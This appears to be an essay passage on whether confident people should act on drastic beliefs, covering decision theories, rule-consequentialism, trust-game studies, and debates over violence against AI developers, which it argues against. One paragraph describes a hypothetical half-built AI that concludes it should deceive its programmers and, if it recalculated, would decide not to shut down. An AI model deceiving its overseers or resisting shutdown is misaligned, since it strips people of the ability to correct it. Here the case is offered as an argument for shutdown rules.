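Most of these people don't need a theory of policies to see why they should abstain. If one of them can't tell which group she is in, her credence that she is right should be 0.1, and acting is worth 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 20 = −13. This credence is a belief about her own reliability, and the commenter in the 2020 exchange could include it in the calculation like any other belief. The case is harder when one of the ten who are right has good evidence that she is, because acting is then worth nearly +50 for her.

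A more selective policy might allow her to act. Suppose that a check, such as an independent reading by a colleague, clears nine of the ten who are right and nine of the 90 who are wrong. "Act when sure and cleared" then gives 9 × 50 − 9 × 20 = 270, which beats abstaining. But if people apply the check to themselves, and 30 of those who are wrong decide they have passed, the total is 9 × 50 − 30 × 20 = −150. So the best policy is whichever rule gives the best results when the people following it may be mistaken, and that isn't always abstaining.

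### Agreements and plans

If no such check exists, the ten need some other reason to abstain. The philosopher David Gauthier offered one in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that keeping agreements can be rational even for someone who cares only about her own interests. A "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever doing so benefits her, while a "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements that benefit everyone, as long as she expects enough others to keep them too.

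Suppose two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while someone who cheats a cooperator gets 4. Suppose also that people cooperate only with those they consider trustworthy, and can always recognise a constrained maximiser. A constrained maximiser then gets 3. A straightforward maximiser who passes for trustworthy with probability t gets 4t + (1 − t), or 1 + 3t. She does better than the constrained maximiser only if she fools people more than two-thirds of the time.

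The ten can make a similar bargain. They want the 90 to hold back, which would prevent 1,800 units of harm. The 90 feel just as sure, and may refuse to hold back unless the ten do too. By abstaining, the ten would give up 500 units and gain 1,800. This answer works only if their restraint leads the 90 to hold back. If the 90 will act anyway, even a constrained maximiser is free to act.

Derek Parfit objected that a useful disposition can still lead to irrational acts. If a robber threatens to torture someone until she opens her safe, she might do well to take a drug that makes her temporarily mad, because threats would no longer work on her. It doesn't follow that what she does while mad is rational.

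In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen considered a person who makes a plan and is later tempted to drop it. Before any of the 100 has investigated, each can work out that a plan to act when sure is worth −13 to her on average, so she plans to abstain. Later she becomes sure. A "resolute" chooser sticks to the plan because she adopted it, even though she would act if she were deciding afresh. This would be mere obstinacy if she had learned something that her plan didn't allow for, but the plan already covered what to do if she became sure.

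### Three decision theories on the same example

Decision theorists also disagree about what to count as a result of an act. Under causal decision theory, a person should compare what each of her possible acts would cause. Under evidential decision theory, which uses Jeffrey's formula, she should compare how good she should expect things to be given each act. The difference matters when her act is evidence about something it doesn't cause, such as what other people will do.

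Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a third theory, under which a person should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If 99 other people decide by the same function, she is in effect choosing for all of them.

Consider one of the ten who is certain that she is right. If the other 99 all act, they do 9 × 50 − 90 × 20 = −1,350. The theories advise her as follows:

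| | The others decide independently | The others reason exactly as she does | The others act on impulse, from a rebellious temperament she may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Act | Act | Act |
| Evidential | Act | Abstain | Abstain |
| Functional | Act | Abstain | Act |

On the causal theory, she should act, because acting adds 50 whatever the others do. On the evidential theory, she should abstain if acting would raise by more than 50 ÷ 1,350, or about 4 percentage points, her credence that each of the others acts. On the functional theory, she should abstain in the second column, where the output "act" gives −1,300 and "abstain" gives 0. In the last column, her act may be evidence about the others, but her reasoning doesn't determine what they do. Defenders of the evidential theory often reply that she can tell by introspection how rebellious she feels, and that her act then gives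 her no further evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for their functional theory partly from its results in standard puzzles such as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will rescue her only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. In town, paying no longer affects whether he rescues her, so under both the causal and evidential theories she should keep her money. A driver who predicts people well will therefore leave her in the desert. He will rescue a traveller who follows the functional theory, because he predicts correctly that she will pay.

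LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* describes a more familiar case with the same structure. Someone planning a murder will confess to a priest only if he expects the priest to keep silent. If priests made an exception for murder, would-be murderers wouldn't confess, and no priest would have the chance to save a life by breaking his silence.

The functional theory's weak point, at least as an answer to the ten, is that people rarely reason exactly alike. If all ten but only 20 of the 90 decide by the same function as she does, "act" gives 500 − 400 = +100, and she should act. If the ten have evidence that the others lack, the function can also take that evidence as an input and give different outputs for different people. She then has to decide whether her evidence is really different or only feels different, and she could be wrong about that too.

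All three theories use the belief that other people reason as she does. But even if a causal and a functional theorist agree on that belief, and on every other credence and utility, they can still disagree about what she should do.

### The charge of rule-worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that a consequentialist should not follow rules in this way. In a 1956 paper, he used the term "rule-worship" for keeping a rule because it generally does good, even when one knows that breaking it this time would do more. If one of the ten knows that she is right, abstaining sacrifices 50 units of good to follow a rule whose only purpose is to do good.

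Rule-consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. Brad Hooker, who defends this view in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), argues that a rule-consequentialist need not aim to produce as much good as possible. She may hold the view because it fits and explains her firmest moral convictions better than its rivals do. If so, she doesn't defeat her own purpose by keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good.

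Adopting the rule "act only if you are right" would lead to −1,300, rather than the +500 it would total if people followed it perfectly, because the 90 who are wrong would think they were following it too. This is a good reason to teach people the simpler rule, but it doesn't fully answer Smart, whose example was about someone who *knows*. If one of the ten can prove to everyone else that she is right, it is hard to see what her abstaining achieves. But a person with a striking belief is rarely in that position.

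Hooker's rules include one that requires people to prevent disasters, even if they must break other rules to do so. Without it, the theory might forbid the engineer to force a lock even to save a town. But this exception covers exactly the situations that people with drastic beliefs think they are in.

### Binding oneself against one's own reasoning

Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) defends rules against doing something "even if it's the right thing to do". His example is that nobody should ever murder an innocent person who has helped them, because anyone who thinks such a murder is right is far more likely to be mistaken than correct.

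One of his two reasons for having such rules is that people run on "corrupted hardware", meaning that their reasoning tends to favour themselves. Alignment Forum's *Ethical injunction* summarises an evolutionary explanation. Abusing power gives people an advantage, but those who seem likely to abuse it find it hard to get. The people who do best therefore sincerely believe that power won't corrupt them, but it does. So when someone concludes that she should rob a bank for the greater good, the most likely explanation is that her reasoning has gone wrong. Robbing the bank might still be right, just as a lottery ticket might win, but she isn't justified in acting on that chance.

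His other reason is that some acts occasionally go disastrously wrong in ways the person deciding didn't foresee. Suppose a lie usually gains 10 but has some chance of losing 1,000. The lie is worth telling only if that chance is below about 1%. Someone whose model leaves out the disaster will expect to gain 10.

Yudkowsky objects to redoing the calculation with both problems included, because the same mind would be doing it. In the case of the lie, the liar would have to judge whether the chance of a disaster she can't picture is above or below 1%, when she would like it to be below. He adds that people who decide they have outgrown an ethical rule nearly always end up with a more lenient one. If they were only correcting errors, some of them should end up stricter. This is his impression of people who have argued with him, but it is still useful for a person to check whether it is true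 of her.

He introduces the idea with a half-built AI system whose goals may contain mistakes. Its programmers might give it a rule to shut down at once if it ever concludes that it should deceive them. That conclusion would be strong evidence of a fault in its goals, and if a system with faulty goals recalculated whether to shut down, it would probably decide not to.

Several readers objected, including Toby Ord, who commented that it is confused to say that someone shouldn't do a thing even if it is right. He said Yudkowsky should instead say "even if you are exceedingly confident" that it is right. Yudkowsky preferred his own wording because he thought the weaker version would let readers imagine that they could reliably tell what is right from what merely seems right. Ord's version is more accurate and is strong enough for the argument.

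Another reader asked which rules deserve this protection, since many societies would put "never question our noble leader" on the list. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on the rule's record. Suppose people who defied a rule turned out to be right 90% of the time, but each failure did a hundred times as much damage as each success did good. Defying the rule would then be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 on average. This test is sensible, but it again requires a calculation, this time about which rules to adopt, and people have to do it with the same corrupted hardware. They can, however, do it calmly and in advance, and check one another's work.

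A third commenter, Tom McCabe, said he would have bombed Hitler's car in 1942 even if it had been full of babies. He pointed out that selfish bias could hardly explain this, since he would probably have been tortured to death for it. (Another reader answered that McCabe was assuming Hitler's death would stop the war or the killing.)

Yudkowsky doubts that any such rule should hold in every state of knowledge. He describes the Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry in the Second World War to keep its cargo of heavy water from the German nuclear programme. The ferry's watchman had found them on board and agreed to keep quiet, believing they were running from the Gestapo. They decided not to warn him, and 18 people died. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb even if the ferry had arrived, but says he can't criticise what the saboteurs did.

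### Alexander's search for a general rule

Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026) looks for a general test of which rules, if any, should override a person's own calculation. It starts with the rule against assassinating elected leaders. Bad policies can kill thousands of people, and every leader has some armed opponent who thinks killing that leader would be for the greater good. Without the rule, there would be constant attempts until the country fell apart or became a police state.

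Alexander gives two reasons why a particular assassin should hold back, one for each group in the example of the 100. Most would-be assassins are wrong about what would follow. A few may be brilliant forecasters who are right, but they should still hold back because they know that far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than actually are, and that the only stable arrangement is for everybody to refuse to act on such forecasts.

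His first attempt at a general test is the familiar advice to act as if everyone would follow the same principle. This rules out assassination, but it also seems to imply that Ukraine should abolish its army, because war would end if every country did so. If Ukraine did this alone, the result would be a disaster.

Alexander then tries the rule "Don't be the first person to defect from a generally functioning norm". Ukraine can keep its army, because there is no functioning norm against having one. But someone eager to break a norm can always find signs that it has collapsed. Alexander mentions the recent attempts to assassinate Donald Trump, which he doesn't think entitle Republicans to retaliate. The rule fails in a more ordinary case, in which he could get his readers to give more to a very effective charity by exaggerating its benefits. The internet clearly has no functioning norm against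 mild misinformation, so the rule would allow this, but he still thinks he shouldn't do it.

The best version Alexander can find forbids whatever would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that a person who kept it would be cooperating while her enemy defected. Under this version, Ukraine may still arm itself, but Alexander may not mislead his readers, because other bloggers' misinformation isn't aimed at him and doesn't doom him to lose. He thinks he would still be bound by the norm if refusing to mislead them lost him 10% of his subscribers, but he can't say what percentage would release him, or whether he believes a threshold exists.

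The most troubling case for this version comes from an online poll, which asked whether someone should become a concentration camp guard if he could get away with being only 90% as brutal as his colleagues. Others will take the job if he refuses, and he wouldn't be betraying anyone who is holding back, because no one is. Alexander concludes that his test seems to allow it. To forbid it, he would have to act as if everyone would refuse, the same assumption that led Ukraine to disarm. His own exception might have let him avoid this conclusion, because it isn't clear that it covers the guard. A country that disarms alone loses to an enemy that didn't, but a man who turns down the job doesn't lose to the men who take it.

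Alexander was writing about a dispute among people who fear that AI could be catastrophic. Some want to help the least irresponsible AI companies stay ahead, while others want to pause or ban the research through mass politics. Each side worries that the other is breaking a moral rule, the first by supporting companies that are building something so dangerous, and the second by working with unsavoury allies and attracting violent followers. By his final test, he thinks neither side is currently breaking a rule, because supporting AI companies and using mass politics are both already so common.

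### Whose beliefs a rule should refer to

One reply to Alexander is that whether someone breaks a rule of this kind should depend on what she believes. For example, a person who says something false has lied only if she knows it is false. Similarly, someone who works for an AI company crosses a line only if she believes the company is fairly likely to cause great harm. A critic who thinks she is wrong about this should tell her so instead of accusing her of breaking a rule.

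The opposing view is that such a rule is meant to override people's conclusions about consequences. It therefore has to bind people with different beliefs, including those convinced that it gives the wrong answer in their case. It should also bind people with different values, since one of its uses is to let them coordinate.

Each side seems right about a different kind of belief. A rule can depend on what a person believes she is doing, such as whether she thinks her statement is true. But it can't make an exception for people who believe breaking it is for the best, because all 100 people in the example believe that. A rule against entering the control room without permission could excuse an engineer who thought she had permission, but not one who thought that entering would save the town. The AI case is hard because the two kinds of belief overlap, since whether the company is likely to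 cause great harm determines both what its employee is taking part in and whether her joining does more good than harm.

The excuse "I was sure it would help" is also impossible to check. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how such excuses affect cooperation. People in the model first decide whether to contribute to a common project, and observers then decide whether to trust them. Some people have a hardship that makes contributing wasteful, and others only pretend to. Under a flexible norm, observers still trust anyone who seems to have a good excuse, whereas under a rigid norm they trust only those who contributed.

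Suppose a fifth of people face real hardship, 60% of people are trustworthy, and 30% shirk and will fake an excuse when they have none. If a fake excuse succeeds 10% of the time, the share of excused people who are trustworthy is

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.54

If it succeeds 40% of the time, the share falls to about 0.41. When trusting someone is worthwhile only if she is at least 50% likely to be trustworthy, the flexible norm works in the first case and collapses in the second. A rigid norm can survive in the second case, but it makes some people contribute when everyone would be better off if they didn't. Lie-Panis and colleagues expect rigid norms to be more common among strangers than among friends and family. Their model may explain why societies refuse to consider certain excuses, but it doesn't show that someone with a genuine excuse has no reason to act on it.

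### Whether people trust those who follow rules

Gauthier's argument depends on others recognising and rewarding people who keep to rules. Psychologists have tested something close to this with the trust game. One player receives some money and can send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return.

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) told players how their partner had answered a moral dilemma. In the best-known dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Some partners had said that killing is just wrong, and others that it is better to save five lives than one. The table gives the average share of the money that players sent. The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between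 the averages in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Dilemma | Players | Sent to a partner who rejected the killing | Sent to a partner who accepted it | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man off the footbridge (for real money) | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Drop him through a trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Divert the trolley towards one worker | 122 | 53% | 59% | 0.17 (not significant) |
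| Kill a trapped soldier who begs not to be left to torturers | 145 | 51% | 64% | 0.33 |

In a larger experiment with 740 people, the footbridge effect shrank to 0.31, and the amounts sent again did not differ significantly when the trolley could be diverted. The soldier case suggests that players weren't rewarding obedience to a rule as such. Everett and colleagues think players were looking for respect for other people, which can mean refusing to use a stranger's body to stop the trolley, or granting a dying man's request.

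Some later studies support the footbridge result. FORRT's replication database lists a 2017 replication as successful in its entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. In *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025), people who saw someone make a utilitarian judgment entrusted 3.73 tokens on average, compared with 6.89 among those who saw the opposite judgment. The two groups had been about equally trusting beforehand. The effect was large, with the judgment accounting for roughly a fifth of the variation that other measured factors left unexplained.

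Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, reached a different conclusion with 930 participants. In their dilemma, a doctor can divert gas from a room of patients into a room with one soldier. They varied details such as the number of patients and whether the gas was lethal, but these affected trust much less than whether the two players agreed. Participants who favoured diverting the gas sent about 2.7 more credits, out of 10, to a partner who agreed with them than to one who didn't. Those who opposed it sent about 1.5 more to a partner who also opposed it. Most participants favoured diverting the gas, so utilitarians were trusted more overall.

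In a pilot study, Bostyn and colleagues also asked about flooding a small town to save a larger one. People trusted those who would flood the small town more than those who wouldn't, so an engineer who opened the gates to save a town might not lose people's trust.

The studies also leave some doubt about whether this trust is deserved. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) had people play for real money. Players sent more to partners who had rejected the killing (69.2% against 57.7%, according to Capraro and colleagues' 2019 correction), but those partners were no more trustworthy than the others.

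None of these dilemmas directly shows how people react to calculation, because a partner could have calculated and still refused to push the man. In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) came closer by letting people look up what helping would cost them before deciding whether to help. Those who helped without looking were more trustworthy, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. Gauthier's argument depends on observers noticing the difference. If observers mostly reward people who share their moral views, someone who keeps a rule can expect credit mainly from people who already agree with it.

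## Judging the argument "if you really believed it, you would act"

When someone states an alarming belief, others often judge the claim by what that person does. If an engineer announces that a dam will fail tonight and then goes home, one neighbour may conclude that she doesn't really believe it. Another may reason that her belief would justify breaking into a control room and that nobody should do that, so the dam must be safe.

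Critics often conflate inferring that someone is insincere because they don't act on a belief with inferring that the belief is false because of what it would justify. Each inference is sometimes sound, but they go wrong for different reasons.

### Inaction as evidence of insincerity

Suppose a critic thinks that 90% of the people who profess some alarming belief are sincere. He also thinks that 99.9% of sincere believers never do anything drastic about it, and that insincere ones never do either. When he learns that a particular believer has done nothing drastic, Bayes' rule puts his new credence in her sincerity at

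(0.9 × 0.999) ÷ (0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.8999

He is still 90% confident that she meant what she said, to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. He should have expected her to do nothing drastic whether or not she was sincere, so her not acting is almost no evidence against her sincerity. For his confidence to fall to even odds, he would have to think that eight out of nine sincere believers act drastically.

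The result is very different for acts that sincere believers usually perform. The table keeps the starting credence at 90% and assumes that insincere people never perform the act.

| Share of sincere believers who would perform the act | Credence in her sincerity after she fails to perform it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 99% | 8% |

If the engineer says the dam will fail tonight and then puts her children to bed in the valley below it, her neighbour has good reason to doubt her. Moving the children is easy, lawful and likely to work, and nearly every parent who believed her story would do it. Breaking into the control room has none of these features. A critic testing someone's sincerity should therefore look for a modest act that anyone with ordinary desires would have reason to take if they held the belief.

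Even modest acts can be poor tests of what someone believes. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that civilisation will collapse before she retires still gives herself a 30% chance of needing a pension, so her pension contributions don't show that she is insincere.

The critic may point to a whole movement instead of one person. If it has 100,000 sincere members and 0.1% of them would act drastically, there should have been about 100 drastic acts. If there have been none, either fewer members are sincere than the critic thought or sincere people act even more rarely than he assumed, and he still has to decide which.

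### How often radical opinions lead to radical acts

Research on political violence suggests that sincere people rarely act. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at its base, then sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top people who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists.

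A person can be near the top of the opinion pyramid and at the bottom of the action pyramid, or the reverse. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that about 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. Some people who do take radical action had no strong opinions beforehand, and joined a group because of friends, excitement or a grudge. If the critic uses 99% instead of 99.9% in his calculation, his credence that the believer is sincere falls from 90% to 89.9%.

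Estimates like this partly depend on polls, which can exaggerate how many people hold radical opinions. In *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence* (2022), Sean Westwood and colleagues used four survey experiments with 4,904 people to show that inattentive respondents and vague questions had inflated earlier results. The median estimate of support for partisan violence was 18.5% in earlier research, but 2.9% with better questions and attentive respondents.

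This partly supports the critic, because some people who seem to hold radical opinions without acting on them never held those opinions. But 2.9% of American adults is still more than 7 million people, and very few of them commit political violence.

Meta-analyses also find a loose link between opinion and action. David Wallace and colleagues, in *Which Behaviors Do Attitudes Predict?* (2005), combined the results of 797 studies of all kinds of behaviour. The average correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.30 for behaviour that was both harder and under more social pressure than average. At 0.30, differences in attitude account for only about 9% of the variation in what people do.

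Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues, in *Cognitive and Behavioral Radicalization* (2021), reviewed more than 100 studies of radicalisation. They analysed radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately, and many of the risk factors they examined were ones criminologists already use to explain ordinary crime. This research doesn't measure how often people who sincerely expect a catastrophe turn violent, but it makes it hard to defend the assumption that most of them would.

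### When an ugly implication counts against a belief

The other neighbour argued that the engineer should break in if the dam is failing, that she should not break in, and that the dam is therefore not failing. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is unclear how he could know that she should not break in. If he thinks breaking in would be wrong whatever state the dam is in, he should reject his first premise. If he thinks it would be wrong only because the dam is sound, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

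Rejecting a belief because of what it would lead people to do is a mistake that logicians call an appeal to consequences. The strength of concrete, for example, doesn't depend on what people would do if they knew how strong it was. The argument is even weaker when the critic says only that a belief *might* lead someone to do something terrible, because a true belief can do that as easily as a false one.

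Moral views are different, because they are partly views about which acts are right. If a theory tells Smart's ruler to destroy the world painlessly, the judgment that he should not is direct evidence against the theory. How much it counts depends on how reliable such judgments are. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in the theory. She thinks she would find the act abhorrent with probability 0.95 if the theory were false, and with probability 0.2 if it were true. Since she does find it abhorrent, her credence should fall to

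(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.24

If she thinks there is a 0.9 probability that her upbringing would have made her recoil even from a correct theory, her credence should fall only to about 0.59. This possibility isn't far-fetched, since many people once felt similarly certain that interracial marriage was wrong.

The implication also has to follow from the moral view itself. If it depends on a doubtful factual premise, such as the claim that an act of violence would save many lives, the critic may have refuted only that premise. A horrifying recommendation can be a good reason to recheck the whole chain of reasoning, as Yudkowsky argued with his example of robbing a bank for the greater good, but rechecking the factual premises still requires evidence about them.

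### Opponents of abortion

In 2009 a gunman killed George Tiller, an American doctor who performed late abortions, and the National Right to Life Committee condemned the killing. The journalist William Saletan argued in *Slate* that people who call abortion murder but reject what the gunman did should ask themselves what they really believe.

Inferring insincerity from inaction is a mistake here. About one in eight American adults, or more than 30 million people, tell Gallup that abortion should be illegal in all circumstances. The National Abortion Federation counts 11 murders in attacks on abortion providers since 1993. Even if only 1% of those 30 million sincerely thought abortion was murder, that would be 300,000 people, of whom at most 11, or about one in 27,000, have killed over it. A critic who calls the rest insincere because they haven't killed has to assume that sincere opponents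 would kill far more often than people with other radical opinions do.

Saletan's version is stronger than this, because he pointed to what people condemn, and condemning a killing takes little effort. A critic can ask an opponent of abortion whether she would equally condemn a bystander who used force against a man about to kill a classroom of children. If she wouldn't, she should be able to explain the difference.

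She could have several reasons for not acting. Killing one doctor wouldn't end abortion. She may also think that only the state should use force against something the law allows, or that a private person may not kill even to save others. If none of these is her real reason, she probably thinks that embryos matter a great deal but less than children do, and has overstated a sincere belief.

Toby Ord's *The Scourge* (2008) makes the other kind of argument, which rejects a belief because of what it implies. Ord describes a disease that kills more than half of all people, then reveals that it is real if embryos have the same moral status as adults. Well over half of human embryos may die naturally, mostly within weeks of conception. If embryos have full moral status, he argues, these deaths are one of the greatest problems of our time, and we should do almost everything in our power to prevent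 them. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so he thinks people should give up the claim about moral status.

The size of the problem isn't in much doubt. There are roughly 130 million births a year. If 60% of embryos die before birth, and we ignore deliberate abortions, about 195 million die each year. The biologist Gavin Jarvis, in *Early Embryo Mortality in Natural Human Reproduction* (2016), thinks the highest published estimates are exaggerated and cites an analysis that puts losses at 40–60%. Even a 40% loss implies about 87 million deaths a year, compared with about 60 million among people who have been born.

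Ord attacks a moral claim by showing what it implies about what matters, so his argument is not an appeal to consequences. One reply is that natural losses are nobody's fault, whereas abortion is a deliberate killing. But cancer is usually nobody's fault either, and people spend a lot of money fighting it. A better reply is that medicine can do little about most early losses, many of which involve severe genetic defects. That would excuse people for not preventing the deaths now, but it would not explain why so few of them want to fund research.

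Nicholas Colgrove, Bruce Blackshaw and Daniel Rodger reject this whole family of arguments in *Prolife Hypocrisy*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Critics typically say what a consistent opponent of abortion would do, such as fight miscarriage or adopt frozen embryos, observe that opponents don't do it, and accuse them of inconsistency. Colgrove and his co-authors find four problems:

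- Opponents of abortion differ from one another, so a charge that fits some of them doesn't fit all.
- Critics draw conclusions from one belief in isolation, and these often fail once they consider the other beliefs that opponents hold.
- People can act on the same belief in many ways, and a critic has no right to pick one of them as the test.
- Showing that people are hypocrites doesn't show that abortion is permissible.

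They add that critics should not want the charge to succeed, because an opponent of abortion could respond by becoming more consistent and doing more of what the critic dislikes.

The point about isolated beliefs is the best answer to Saletan. The engineer's calculation illustrated it, because the recommendation depended on premises she hadn't stated. The last of the four problems is a good answer to anyone who treats hypocrisy as a refutation, but it doesn't answer Ord, whose argument would be just as strong if every opponent of abortion worked day and night to prevent miscarriage. William Simkulet, replying in the same journal, maintains that the apparent inconsistencies do undermine the case against abortion. He may be right about arguments like Ord's, because people's lack of concern about natural losses is some evidence that full moral status is hard to believe on reflection.

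### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In 2026 the same two inferences became central to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some people think that AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. For years, others had told them that if they really believed this, they would use violence.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan the same day. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that he travelled to the city to kill Altman, threatened people at OpenAI's headquarters, and carried a document that called for killing AI executives. He is presumed innocent.

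He faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and local charges that include attempted murder. He denied the attempted murder charge, and his lawyer blamed "a mental health crisis" (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). At a hearing on 8 July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

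PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, said the man accused of attacking Sam Altman had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its online forum over two years. According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), the group said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that it had flagged one as ambiguous. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, the attack is poor evidence of what sincere fear of AI leads people to do.

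Groups that campaign about the danger condemned the attack, and some of their critics took the condemnation as an admission of insincerity or cowardice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). One critic wrote that people who believed all this and were unwilling to be violent must be cowards. Another said that nobody could coherently expect Altman to cause human extinction and also insist that no one stop him by force.

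Other critics argued in the opposite direction, saying that it was wrong to claim the danger exists because people who believed in it might support violence. Mowshowitz describes the result as a trap, in which critics say that campaigners who support violence are dangerous and must be stopped, and that those who oppose it don't mean what they say and can be ignored.

A critic can't consistently treat both violence and peacefulness among believers as evidence that AI is safe. His current credence should equal the average of the credences he would have after each possible observation, weighted by how likely he is to observe it. Suppose his credence that AI threatens everyone is 0.2, and he would lower it to 0.1 if believers turned violent. Then he has to raise it above 0.2 if they stay peaceful. He could avoid this inconsistency by treating peacefulness only as evidence that believers are insincere,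 but on the figures above it is very weak evidence of that.

The consequences of a belief matter when deciding whether and how to express it. Mowshowitz advises people who fear AI not to call its developers murderers or evil, even if they think the description is accurate, because such words carry more risk than benefit. He thinks people who believe that building superhuman AI would kill everyone should still say so, though a White House official had treated statements like that as incitement. One of Mowshowitz's readers objected that people are responsible for the foreseeable effects of what they do, as drunk drivers are. That is a reasonable argument about what to say in public, but it doesn't affect whether the prediction is true.

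### Whether violence could prevent extinction

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky mocks the appeal to consequences by imagining laws of physics that prevent a proposition from being true if it could justify violence. But his main reply is that unlawful violence could not prevent extinction, so even someone certain of the danger has no reason to commit it.

He argues that a ban on superhuman AI would have to be effective everywhere, because an AI built in another country could kill people just as easily. Companies and researchers are replaceable. If the head of an AI laboratory tried to shut it down, its owners would fire him, and if one company collapsed, others would buy its computer chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people.

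This is a claim about w, the chance that the act would work, in the engineer's inequality, p × w × L > k × D. If w is zero, the left side is zero, however confident she is in the danger and however many lives are at stake. Yudkowsky gives the example of a parent whose child may have cancer. Asking how sure the parent must be before killing puppies makes no sense, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

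One of his readers thought this comparison missed how an attacker is likely to reason. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but an AI executive does help develop AI, so an attacker may think that removing him would at least gain time. The objection seems fair, and if so, the argument depends on the claim that people are replaceable.

The possibility of gaining time also makes it hard to insist that w is exactly zero. But a person who hopes to gain time has to consider what else the violence would change. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that the remaining 10% consists entirely of the chance that governments agree to stop it. An attack might cause a delay that improves humanity's chances by 0.01 percentage points. If it also discredited the campaign for an agreement and cost it a tenth of its chance of success, the total would be

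10 + 0.01 − 1 = 9.01%

and she would have made extinction more likely. These figures are invented, but campaigners give plausible reasons for expecting a loss of this kind. Violence helps opponents to discredit a movement, gives governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and may lead them to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. On this view w is negative.

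Greater certainty of extinction does not necessarily make violence more attractive, though some critics think it must, because someone who is sure of extinction has nothing to lose. If her credence in extinction were 1, she would also be certain that violence would fail to prevent it. If it is a little below 1, she needs to ask how extinction might still be avoided, and protect those chances.

Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would put specialised AI chips under international supervision, and he has said that the countries backing it should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike if diplomacy fails. He distinguishes this from private violence because people can learn what a law forbids and avoid its penalties. He compares the problem to nuclear weapons after 1945. People who expected their spread to end in a nuclear war worked for international controls rather than attacking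 the owners of uranium mines, since such attacks would not have removed any country's incentive to build a bomb.

### The record of violent and nonviolent campaigns

Yudkowsky also appeals to statistics on the success of nonviolent movements. The best-known come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), a study of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The political scientists counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim and had a clear effect on the outcome. By this standard, 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. One of their explanations is that many more people will join a nonviolent campaign.

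The study has limits as evidence about AI. Its campaigns had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence, while a single-issue cause in a democracy has none of these aims. Chenoweth and Stephan also couldn't assign methods at random, so campaigns may have chosen nonviolence where they already had a good chance of winning. Success rates have fallen since the study. Chenoweth's 2020 article *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* puts them at under 34% for nonviolent revolutions since 2010 and about 8% for violent ones. Nonviolence still succeeds more often, but it looks much less reliable than it did.

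Attacks by small groups seem to do worse than rebellions. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 groups on the US government's list of foreign terrorist organisations. The groups had 42 policy aims between them and achieved three.

For causes within a democracy, the closest evidence is about protest. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5% in presidential elections. Wasow estimated the effect of violent protests in 1968 using rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, and found that the violence probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%.

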